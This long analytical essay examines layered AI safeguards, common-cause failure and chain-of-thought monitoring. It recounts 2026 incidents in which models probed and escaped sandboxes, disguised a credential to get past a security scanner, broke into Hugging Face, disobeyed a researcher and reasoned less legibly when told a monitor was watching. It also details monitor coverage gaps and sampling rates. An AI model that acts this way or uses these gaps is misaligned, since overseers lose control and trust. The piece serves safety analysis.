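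These rules don't prevent every accident. In 2014, a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent anthrax samples to less secure laboratories, believing the bacteria were dead. Some may have been alive, and dozens of employees had to be treated as possibly exposed. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it assumed its test machines were offline without checking.

Biologists can usually choose a biosafety level because they know what the organism does. AI developers run tests partly to find out what a new model can do, so they have to choose its containment before they have the results. When an organism is closely related to one that requires the highest biosafety level, American guidance has laboratories handle it at that level until they have enough evidence to decide otherwise. An AI developer could similarly assume that a new model is at least as dangerous as the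 last one. That precaution would still be too weak if the new model was much more capable, because a model, unlike a virus, might try to escape its containment.

The comparison with a virus laboratory is least helpful for internal use, because AI companies use their models to write software and do research, whereas a laboratory doesn't use its viruses to do its work. Completely isolating a model would make it safer but of little use to the company. METR's minimum requirement is a test for dangerous abilities before staff start using a model widely. This would at least make developers decide how much access to give the model before they depend on it.

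## Whether several imperfect safeguards add up to a strong one

A company that wants its staff to use a model can't isolate it completely or test it in every situation the staff will create. Developers answer both problems with defence in depth, which means using several layers of safeguards. OpenAI said in its 2025 statement of principles that it had borrowed the approach from aerospace, nuclear power and self-driving cars. The protection this gives depends on how often the layers fail at the same time.

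### OpenAI's four layers

In November 2026 OpenAI described four layers of protection, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) sets out in detail:

- Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend.
- Sandboxing and other security measures limit the files, tools and networks the model can reach.
- Blocking safeguards assess users' requests and the model's actions, and stop the dangerous ones.
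- Monitoring picks out unusual behaviour so that software or staff can investigate and step in.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment to prevent harm. It has put three barriers around its models. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

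When staff start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. The model needs this access to be useful, so the company has to depend less on sandboxing and more on alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring. After public release, the company relies mostly on alignment and blocking safeguards, and adds investigations that look for patterns across many accounts.

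The layers therefore depend on each other over time. OpenAI loosens the sandbox partly because tests and monitoring suggest the model is well aligned. If the monitors missed a problem during research, the company would loosen the sandbox while the model still needed tighter restrictions.

### Multiplying small probabilities

Suppose that three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 100. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same action is

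0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Three mediocre safeguards would add up to an excellent one.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three. Reliability engineers call this fraction beta, and the calculation that uses it the beta-factor model. A shared cause defeats everything with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each safeguard also fails for reasons of its own with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The chance that all three fail is then about

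0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

or one in 1,000, which is a thousand times worse than before. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help. With a beta of 10%, thirty safeguards would be only ten times better than one. Making each of the three safeguards ten times more reliable would cut the risk to one in 10,000, and so would reducing beta to 1%. To get within a factor of two of the original one in a million, the developer would have to ensure that no more than one failure in 10,000 had a shared cause.

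According to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, analysts in practice use the category of common-cause failures for connections they haven't modelled separately. If they know that two pumps share a power supply, they can include that supply in the fault tree. Beta is an allowance for the connections missing from the tree, and engineers in several industries estimate it from a checklist about the equipment's design and operation.

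This crude model assumes that the shared cause defeats every component, as PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* explains. More detailed models give separate probabilities for two or three components failing together. The one in 1,000 is not an estimate for OpenAI's safeguards, since both the 1% and the 10% are invented. Still, the calculation shows that a developer who knows how often each safeguard fails, but not how often they fail together, knows very little about how reliable the whole system is.

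### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Physical parts often wear out at different times, so engineers have some reason to treat their failures as independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning doesn't apply to mistakes in a program's design. Some engineers hoped to make those mistakes independent by having separate teams write the same program. In this approach, called N-version programming, all the versions run at once and a majority vote decides the output.

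In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

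Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right results more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed together.

The shared faults turned up at both universities, so the students hadn't simply picked up the same habits from the same teachers. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the task required. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. They also suspected that ordinary testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves those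 that many programmers make. If so, testing safeguards one at a time may leave the weaknesses they share.

The extra programs did help, though. This table uses the experiment's published counts to work out the average for every possible pair and trio of programs:

| | Observed joint failures per million tests | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs | 13 | 0.4 |
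| Three programs | 1.1 | 0.0002 |

Two programs failed together over thirty times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, but still about fifty times less often than a single program failed. Adding a third program made joint failures another twelve times rarer. Redundancy therefore made failures much rarer, but all three programs still failed together thousands of times more often than the product of their failure rates would suggest.

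The programs in the experiment were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not hold for other programs, and said that it didn't make N-version programming useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the work anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of describing it inaccurately.

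Cost used to discourage people from writing several versions of a program. Language models have made this much cheaper, and programmers have started experimenting with it again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But versions from one language model could easily share more mistakes than versions by 27 different students.

### What AI safeguards have in common

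For two programs to fail together, they need a shared cause of failure and something that triggers it in both at once. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) uses this distinction to adapt the beta-factor model to software in digital control systems. The distinction also fits AI safeguards well. For example, two monitors might both be bad at recognising a certain kind of deception, and reading the same transcript could expose that weakness in both at once.

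OpenAI uses another model to monitor every frontier training run, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If the monitor is similar to the model being trained, both may accept the same bad excuse for misbehaving.

Safeguards that look different can share a weakness if they are built from the same training data. A developer might collect examples of misbehaviour, train its model to avoid them, and use the same examples to build its filters and monitors. A kind of misbehaviour missing from those examples could then get past all the safeguards. A monitor from another company would be more independent, but probably not completely, since AI companies train their models on much of the same public text.

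Layers of safeguards can also depend on the same system. Control Room, the service OpenAI uses to stop research models within 35 seconds, must authorise every request for output from those models. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that OpenAI put the control at this point because the software there is uniform, whereas researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs. A single checkpoint is easier to inspect than hundreds of scattered ones, but every stop order now depends on it. OpenAI designed the service to refuse all requests if it breaks down, which deals with an outage but wouldn't help if a fault made it approve requests it should refuse.

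Two barriers that run different programs aren't independent if both programs contain the same flawed component. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, while testing its defences in the autumn, found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool built into several popular web programs. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards. OpenAI says it has repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

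A single misunderstanding can weaken two safeguards, even without an attack. OpenAI describes an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent interpreted this as including notifications from the monitoring system and disabled security alerts. This was an alignment failure, because the user hadn't meant that, and it also weakened the monitoring that should have reported the failure.

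### Why a search is worse than a random fault

A filter that misses one dangerous action in 100 fails systematically rather than at random. For example, it might always stop 99 kinds of action and always miss the hundredth. The 1% is an average over the actions that happen to come up, so the filter fails every time an agent uses the kind it misses.

When faults occur at random, a tiny overlap between the safeguards' gaps is nearly harmless, because actions rarely fall into it. But a capable system that looks for a way through can use any overlap it finds, however small.

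Monitoring helps most, however, by catching an agent while it is still searching for a way past the safeguards. An agent that makes a million independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If monitors notice 99% of failed attempts and staff stop the agent the first time one is noticed, it will usually get only one attempt. The danger is greatest when an agent can fail without consequence, as in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI's agents could keep probing because nobody had stopped them.

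### Whether people can still read the reasoning

Monitoring can limit an agent's attempts only if it reveals what the agent is doing, and OpenAI's monitors depend heavily on the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI said in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final answers. Investigators also need this reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped review the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that the work would have been much harder without the transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). If written reasoning stopped being informative, alignment tests, live monitoring and later investigations would all get worse at once.

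OpenAI had studied whether models could control their written reasoning in ways that made it less informative, and had concluded that this was unlikely to be a major risk. But in September 2026, the company reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In one set of tests, OpenAI asked models to alter how they wrote their reasoning. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra also wrote less in one evaluation when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading.

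OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. It based this largely on tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors, which show that the model can do so but not that it tends to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside ordinary text. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, was still "deeply worried" by the trend. In a post quoted by The Stack, he wrote that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

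Astra's design may be part of the cause. Fortune (2026) described reports that OpenAI had built the model using a method in which some of the reasoning is not in natural language. Several OpenAI researchers, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the original report had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use of the method.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra also set off about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests it behaved better. But a model that is harder to monitor can set off fewer flags without behaving any better. If monitors had caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, the number of flags would have halved even if the two behaved equally badly. Detection probably didn't fall that far, because monitors also see a model's actions. Still, OpenAI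 can't tell from the flags how much of the improvement was real unless it also knows how many cases its monitors missed.

GPT-6.2 Astra evaded these monitors even better in some tests, so Zvi thinks they have lost, or will soon lose, most of their value in the cases that matter most. He accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

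### What the October tests showed

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that itself has several layers. It begins with activation probes, which are simple programs that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent examines the fuller record and decides whether to call in a person.

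The probes are valuable because they don't depend on what the model writes. However, frontier training runs and internal programming work skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The reviewer model therefore covers all of that activity, but the probes are absent during training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment.

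Elsewhere, OpenAI sends for review a random 5% of the activity that its probes do not flag. If a model misbehaved in the same way 60 times without being flagged, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one case was reviewed. The sample is therefore a good way to discover repeated misbehaviour and measure what the probes miss, but a poor defence against a single disastrous action, which would have a 5% chance of being reviewed.

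OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the test, and the main model involved was an older one, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. The replay doesn't show how well the monitors would work on a model that revealed less in its reasoning.

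The DNS incident of 20 September is better evidence because nobody had planned it. The sandbox failed, but monitoring detected the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. Staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI's system now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. The company also added blocks in two separate layers of its network, so that a mistake in one would not by itself let a model out.

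### How a developer could show that layers are independent

People who defend layered safeguards can accept that the layers are not independent and still want more of them. Even in the pessimistic calculation with a beta of 10%, three safeguards are ten times better than one. Also, Knight and Leveson's programs all did the same job, whereas a network barrier and a model that reads transcripts work in very different ways and should have fewer weaknesses in common. A layer that fails can still give people time to respond if another one raises the alarm, as happened in September.

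This is a good argument for adding different kinds of safeguard and for funding the ones that don't need a readable chain of thought, but it gives little reason to think the combination is safe enough for a catastrophe that must never happen. A combination ten times as reliable as a safeguard that fails once in 100 attempts would still fail once in 1,000. The extra time monitoring gives people helps only if they can still stop the model when they get the alert.

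A developer could measure the overlap directly by staging, say, 10,000 cases of misbehaviour and running every case past each monitor, even when another monitor had already caught it. If two monitors each missed 100 cases and their failures were independent, we would expect about one case that both missed. If both missed the same ten cases, those would make up a tenth of each monitor's failures. Outsiders would learn much more from published overlaps than from each monitor's success rate.

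The cases would have to include kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had used to build the monitors. Capable models should also search for cases that several safeguards miss. OpenAI already checks whether its safeguards would detect and contain the misbehaviour that its AI auditors provoke. The developer would have to repeat the tests for each important new model, because two monitors that used to fail separately could fail together on a model that reasons less openly.

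Testing the safeguards together can reveal a large overlap in their failures with fairly few tests, but it can't establish extreme reliability, because the rule of three applies to joint failures too. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability people want from life-critical software, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. To claim a joint failure rate of one in a million, a developer would need both a clean test record and a convincing reason why the safeguards couldn't fail from a shared cause.

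In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims they will assess: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims are not independent either. If models could hide that reasoning, clean results from tests and internal use would be much weaker evidence that they had never attempted subversion.

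## Whether failures come early and visibly enough to learn from

No combination of safeguards will stop every failure, so developers also count on learning from the ones that get through. This works only if people notice a failure, survive it, understand it and correct it in time. Whether there is enough time depends on how long a repair takes compared with how long AI systems take to become markedly more capable. OpenAI's argument that AI progresses continuously doesn't show that there will be enough.

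### Repair time and doubling time

Suppose the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every D months, and a repair takes T months from the first sign of trouble to the last check. By the end of the repair, systems can complete tasks 2^(T/D) times as long as at the start. If the doubling time is four months, that is about 2.8 times as long after a six-month repair and 8 times as long after a one-year repair.

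| Doubling time | After a three-month repair | After a six-month repair | After a one-year repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |

Only the ratio of T to D matters, so repairing faults twice as fast helps as much as halving the speed of progress. A developer can also pause the advance of its own systems while it makes the repair.

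All three doubling times are close to published estimates. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In May, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of a little over four months, using the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time.

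These estimates are least reliable for the most capable models. METR changed its method in March, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May its highest estimate was "at least 16 hours", for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Task length is also only a rough stand-in for danger. METR's tasks have clear goals, whereas the danger from an agent depends on what it can reach, what it does when something blocks it, and whether anyone can follow what it is doing. A 50% success rate is also the wrong standard for harm. An agent that succeeds at a break-in 10% of the time, but can try 20 times without anyone noticing, has about an 88% chance of getting in at least once. A model that handles tasks eight times as long could still be safer than its predecessor if its developer trained it better.

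Longer tasks add directly to the danger, because an agent that works for days meets more obstacles than one that works for minutes and has more chances to get around them in ways nobody wanted.

### How fast aviation learns

In July 1996, TWA Flight 800 exploded off the coast of New York, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators soon suspected that vapour in a fuel tank had ignited, and by the end of the year they recommended making such vapour less flammable. The Federal Aviation Administration issued a rule requiring this in 2008, twelve years after the accident, and gave airlines until 2017 to finish modifying their existing aircraft.

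The lesson was still useful in 2008 because airliners had changed little. AI systems change much faster, so an AI rule that took twelve years to write would be based on systems long out of use.

Regulators can move much faster in an emergency. Nine days after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for pilots to follow if a faulty sensor caused the nose to drop. The order did not fix the underlying fault, and regulators grounded the aircraft only after a second crash four months later.

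Like the aviation industry, AI developers have to choose between a quick measure that leaves the cause in place and a slower repair during which they either pause or accept the risk. Their repairs can be faster because they don't have to refit thousands of aircraft, and OpenAI made some of its repairs in 2026 within days.

### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes one complete round of failure and repair. OpenAI had built a model to work on its own for very long periods. In May, the company announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to the model and monitored what it did.

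Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it had to find a faster way to train a small language model, a task from a public contest. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and submitted its results on GitHub.

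OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. Nobody was hurt, because the model had revealed only a useful training trick. But OpenAI couldn't take the information back, nor could it have done so if the model had published something dangerous.

In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to obtain them. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it used a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It wrote, to the user and in its reasoning, that it did this to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, because each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something no user would approve.

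The tests OpenAI ran before giving staff access had not revealed this behaviour. The company withdrew access and made four kinds of change:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests. Models that did better on these tests also behaved better in later use.
- It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained the new model to remember them.
- It built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user.
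- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a few of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company restored limited access, and by 20 July it had gone several weeks without seeing the model seriously circumvent a safeguard.

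The replay was a reasonable check but not a demanding one, because it used situations that OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI also notes that the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because the company couldn't reconstruct the original conditions exactly. One of the "low-severity" actions was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no harm only because it timed out. High-reliability organisations would treat that as a serious near miss, since the next such command might work.

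An internal OpenAI model had behaved even worse in May, though OpenAI didn't make the incident public until September. According to Infobae's *OpenAI frenó el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados tras un escape* (2026), the "particularly persistent" model was working on a mathematical proof with a researcher and proposed taking another team's work. The researcher told it twice to write its own proof. It agreed, but tried to get the other team's work anyway, and in the process published the researcher's GitHub credential in a public part of GitHub. The researcher alerted the security team, which cancelled the credentials of everyone at OpenAI as a precaution. The company took the model out of use for two weeks. This was probably the same model as in the case of the disguised credential, because the incidents are so similar, although OpenAI's July post doesn't say how long its pause lasted.

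By OpenAI's account, this was iterative deployment working well. The company released the model to a few people, saw what went wrong, withdrew it and improved it. But 20 July was also the day OpenAI worked out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It had apparently finished repairing the long-running model before that break-in, so it already knew that a persistent model might look for ways out of its sandbox. It had not applied that lesson in every setting where it was needed. OpenAI explained in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier training runs, and had not applied it to every run in which models used tools.

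### The August pause

As soon as OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in, it stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the other jobs one by one.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. That is correct unless withdrawing a model from staff counts as a pause.

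OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its post gives two reasons for them, the break-in and early evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber ability. The two would be hard to separate, since a model that is better at breaking into computers is also harder to keep in a sandbox.

The repairs included monitoring, which OpenAI estimated used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Many jobs involving Astra also stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

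### What happened on 20 September

Five weeks after the first announcement, OpenAI paused again. An internal model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web and was not allowed to use the live internet.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the search tool returned nothing useful, so the model tried other search engines, which the network blocked. It then guessed which public benchmark the question came from and looked for the answer in a stored copy. When that failed too, it found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to contact an outside chatbot. It tested the connection by getting the chatbot to name the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions, including four about how to get wider access to the web.

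The incident was an unplanned test of the rules OpenAI had announced in August:

| What OpenAI wanted in August | What happened on 20 September |
|---|---|
| An alert within 30 minutes of monitors picking up worrying behaviour | An alert 12 minutes after the behaviour |
| A pause if staff can't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes | A failed automatic stop, then a manual one after about two and a half hours |
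| No route to the internet through the compromise of a single job or service | A route through a single misconfiguration |

The comparison in the last row is slightly unfair, because nobody had compromised a service and OpenAI had only begun to put its new network rules in place. But those rules were meant to keep untrusted models off the internet, and they didn't. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) called the improvements made after the Hugging Face break-in insufficient. The delay in stopping the run is in a way more worrying, because the alert had worked. The run was supposed to stop by itself, and when it didn't, staff were confused about whether it should have.

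Singh dates the incident to 2 September in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, but accounts of OpenAI's technical report give 20 September. Only the later date fits OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that it resumed training on 1 October after 11 days. Those 11 days start with the incident, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. It later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and announced this on 25 September, so most of the work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

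### What OpenAI changed before and after resuming

OpenAI blocked the route to the chatbot, abandoned the model that had found it, and set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. After the July break-in, the company had kept a few outside connections for jobs such as logging and checking identities. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also escaped from virtual machines, moved between systems, and found ways to communicate with each other when they were supposed to be isolated.

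OpenAI patched the weaknesses and reported them to the software's makers. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That claim rules out only easy exploits, and the models that worry people most are those that could manage difficult ones.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October) describes an "offline world" in which models practise using browsers and other tools on stored web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI hasn't said what improvements in its safeguards would justify reconnecting its models to the internet.

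In November, OpenAI added requirements aimed more directly at the failures in September. Every research job where a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. Control Room, the company's stop system for research models, addresses the failure to stop the run. But its 35-second limit applies only after a person or a monitor has decided to stop the job, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. Under the August rules, staff could take half an hour to make that decision.

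### Learning or recurrence

People who think the loop is working can point to how much faster OpenAI noticed the second failure. In July, it didn't identify its own agents as the attackers until a week after the attack had ended. In September, its monitors raised the alarm in 12 minutes, and the damage was far smaller. OpenAI then deliberately looked for more weaknesses and found many, which is better than waiting for the next model to find them.

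On the other reading, the same kinds of failure kept recurring. Models tried to get around restrictions, looked for answers they weren't supposed to have, and used access that nobody had meant to give them. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* counted at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks during the summer. Those escapes happened with safeguards deliberately lowered, but the September model was doing an ordinary search task in an environment that OpenAI had just strengthened. OpenAI has also described incidents in outside tests. The AI Security Institute had deliberately given the models internet access in one set of tests. In another, run by Irregular, a misconfiguration had left the internet open, the same kind of mistake that had let Anthropic's models out.

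OpenAI clearly got better at noticing when a model had escaped. But by September it had not shown that it could contain a model that kept trying to escape, and its own agents soon found many more ways out.

The limits of the models involved also matter for both readings. In July, more than 30 hours passed between the agents' escape and their break-in at Hugging Face. A two-and-a-half-hour response would have been quick enough to prevent that attack, but too slow if the agents had worked more than twelve times as fast. The September model was only trying to answer a quiz question through a very slow connection.

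The failures were easy to study partly because the models did little to hide them. Even so, OpenAI missed many at the time. Based on its review of past activity, it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research also found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Because such flaws can exist, a period without recorded failures doesn't prove that agents behaved well.

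OpenAI spent a little under five months on this family of failures, from the first probing in May to the resumption on 1 October. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, models would be handling tasks about 2.3 times as long by the end of that period. OpenAI had by then moved on to GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning was harder to monitor, so some of what it had learned about catching failures in the older models was already less useful.

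### Causes and symptoms

A repair can make the model less inclined to misbehave, or it can make misbehaviour harder to carry out, easier to notice or quicker to stop. OpenAI's work on memory is the best example of the first kind. If a model breaks a rule because it has forgotten the rule, helping it remember removes the cause. But forgetting is a poor explanation for the incident in May, when the researcher repeated the instruction and the model agreed to follow it.

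Most of the repairs after 20 September limited what a model can do without changing what it tends to do. They included a blocked route, a faster stop and an offline copy of the web. OpenAI says its training was already penalising the September model for this behaviour, so the reward wasn't reinforcing it. But a penalty comes only after the behaviour, and a model may need many penalties before it stops. The company also said that the state of alignment research was one of its reasons for keeping models offline, which amounts to admitting that it can't yet rely on having removed the cause.

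Treating symptoms can work very well when the hazard doesn't adapt. A guard over a circular saw prevents most injuries even though the blade stays sharp. But OpenAI trains its models to keep trying when something is difficult, so they may find ways around a safeguard. The persistence that helped the long-running model work through an unsolved geometry problem also led it to escape its sandbox. Removing that persistence completely might remove much of what makes the model useful, so the realistic aim is to teach models which obstacles they may get around.

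Training and testing the model offline may also delay some failures until employees start using it with internet access. If the model still tends to look for forbidden routes, OpenAI may discover this only then.

### Data that could tell the difference

To find out whether a repair removed the cause of a failure, a developer would have to count attempts as well as successes. Suppose that in 10,000 long tasks a model tries to get round a restriction 50 times and succeeds 5 times, and that after a repair it never succeeds. If it still tries 50 times in 10,000 tasks, the developer has strengthened the restriction. If it tries only 5 times, the developer has probably changed the model, provided the monitors detect attempts as well as they did before.

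Which kinds of attempt become rarer also matters. If training a model not to disguise credentials also makes it less likely to take other people's answers, the training may have changed a general tendency. If the model only disguises credentials less often, it has probably learned a specific rule. Developers could check this by keeping some kinds of failure out of the training and the monitors' examples, and seeing whether those become rarer too.

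OpenAI has published detailed accounts of individual incidents, but much less of this sort of information. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't said how often it has used Control Room to stop a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms. The figure of more than 100 organisations is also hard to interpret without knowing how much work the agents did, how many attempts failed and how long each incident went unnoticed. Anthropic's figures are more useful because they include the number of test runs as well as break-ins, so other developers could compare their own rates with Anthropic's.

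A developer that counted only serious incidents would take too long to learn whether a repair had worked. Suppose these incidents happen at random, once every two months on average. Even if the repair did nothing, there would be about a 37% chance of no incident in the next two months. The chance of seeing none would fall to 5% over six months, but with task length doubling every four months, the developer's newest systems would by then be handling tasks 2.8 times as long. Failed attempts are much more common than serious incidents, so a developer that counted them could find out whether its repair had worked while still using the repaired model.

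## Whether developers will apply the practices under competition

Counting failed attempts, testing safeguards together and waiting to see whether a repair has worked all take time and computing power. A company that does this may fall behind one that doesn't, so developers may skip even sound practices.

### An account from inside OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October 2026 and explained why in an *Atlantic* essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In three and a half years there, he led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes him as the head of the team that explained to outsiders what the models did and what might go wrong; he isn't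 an engineer, despite the Straits Times headline. He was sceptical about AI catastrophe when he joined in 2023, but by the time he left he could not rule it out.

Robinson describes capable people in a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" and never reaches the level of care he thinks the work needs. He doesn't accuse his colleagues of bad faith. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) dates his time on the Safety Systems team from October 2024 to October 2026. If all 12 launches fell in those two years, he oversaw a new safety report every two months on average.

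He thinks the cause is overconfidence. His colleagues bet early that bigger models would be smarter, and they were right. He argues that people who have succeeded that way expect to solve problems as they come up. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he aimed this criticism at iterative deployment in particular.

Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson asking for two changes. The first is for AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. The second is for researchers to develop new science that ensures AI systems make safe choices when nobody is looking, before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's. The second demand is much stronger. OpenAI could hire an airline safety expert next month, but nobody knows when the new science will arrive, so taken literally the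 demand would stop anyone from building significantly more capable systems until it does.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It has done both. But Robinson was complaining about the usual pace of work, and a company that stops for two weeks after a break-in can still rush during the rest of the year.

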